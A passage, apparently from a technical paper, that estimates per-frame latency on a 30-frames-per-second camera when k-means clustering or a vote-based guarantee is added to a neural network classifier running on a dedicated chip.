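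The claim is stronger for devices with a special chip for neural networks. Such chips often support only standard network layers, so k-means has to run on the main processor. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second has 33 milliseconds to process each one. If the chip runs the classifier in 10 milliseconds and the main processor does 10 billion operations per second, k-means on the pixels raises the total to 24 milliseconds, which is still within the limit. Fast GK-means would add only about 1 millisecond with 16 centres. Clustering overlapping patches would raise the total to about 360 milliseconds, so the camera could process fewer than three pictures per second.

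A guarantee that needs hundreds of votes takes too long to compute for the same camera, whichever codebook it uses. Even if the chip classified a picture in 1 millisecond, 576 votes would take more than half a second, and faster clustering would hardly change that.
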